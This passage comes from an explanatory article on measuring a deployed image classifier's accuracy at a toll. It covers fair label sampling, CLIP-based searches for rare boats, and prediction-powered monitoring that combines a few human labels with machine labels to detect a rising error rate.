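with a margin of about 3 points. Averaging all 278 labels without weights would give 68%, which is far too low. The developer should also report the 40% separately.

To measure accuracy on boats, the sample must include pictures that the classifier labelled as something else, because picking only those labelled "boat" would leave out every boat it mistook for a lorry. If boats are rare, the developer can use a model like CLIP to search the unlabelled pictures for a phrase such as "a boat on a trailer". But the search will tend to find easily recognised boats, so it's better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. A person who looks through every picture from a few randomly chosen days would get a fairer sample.

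After the pilot, a small but regular supply of labels can support continuous monitoring. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with machine-made labels for many more images. The usual form of this idea starts with the error rate that the machine-made labels imply and corrects it:

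$$\text{estimated error} = \text{implied error on unlabelled images} + (\text{true error} - \text{implied error on labelled images})$$

If the machine-made labels imply an error rate of 10% on both the labelled and unlabelled images, but people find a rate of 35% on the labelled ones, the estimate becomes 35%. The machine-made labels can be wrong without biasing the result, as long as the labelled images are a fair sample. When the machine-made labels are good, the large unlabelled set makes the estimate more precise.

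Zhang and colleagues' method raises an alarm when the developer can be confident that the error rate has risen by more than a chosen amount. It guarantees a limit on false alarms however often the developer checks, without assumptions about the type of shift. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so with very few labels the method may take a long time to detect a real problem.

The toll's images are quick to label because anyone can recognise a boat in a photograph. At five seconds each, a person could label 278 of them in less than half an hour, so there is little reason to rely on an estimate made without labels. The case for such estimates is stronger in medicine, where finding the correct answer may require surgery and a laboratory test. Even there, an alarm from unlabelled images is best treated as a reason to obtain some labels, and the absence of an alarm doesn't establish that the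 classifier still works.
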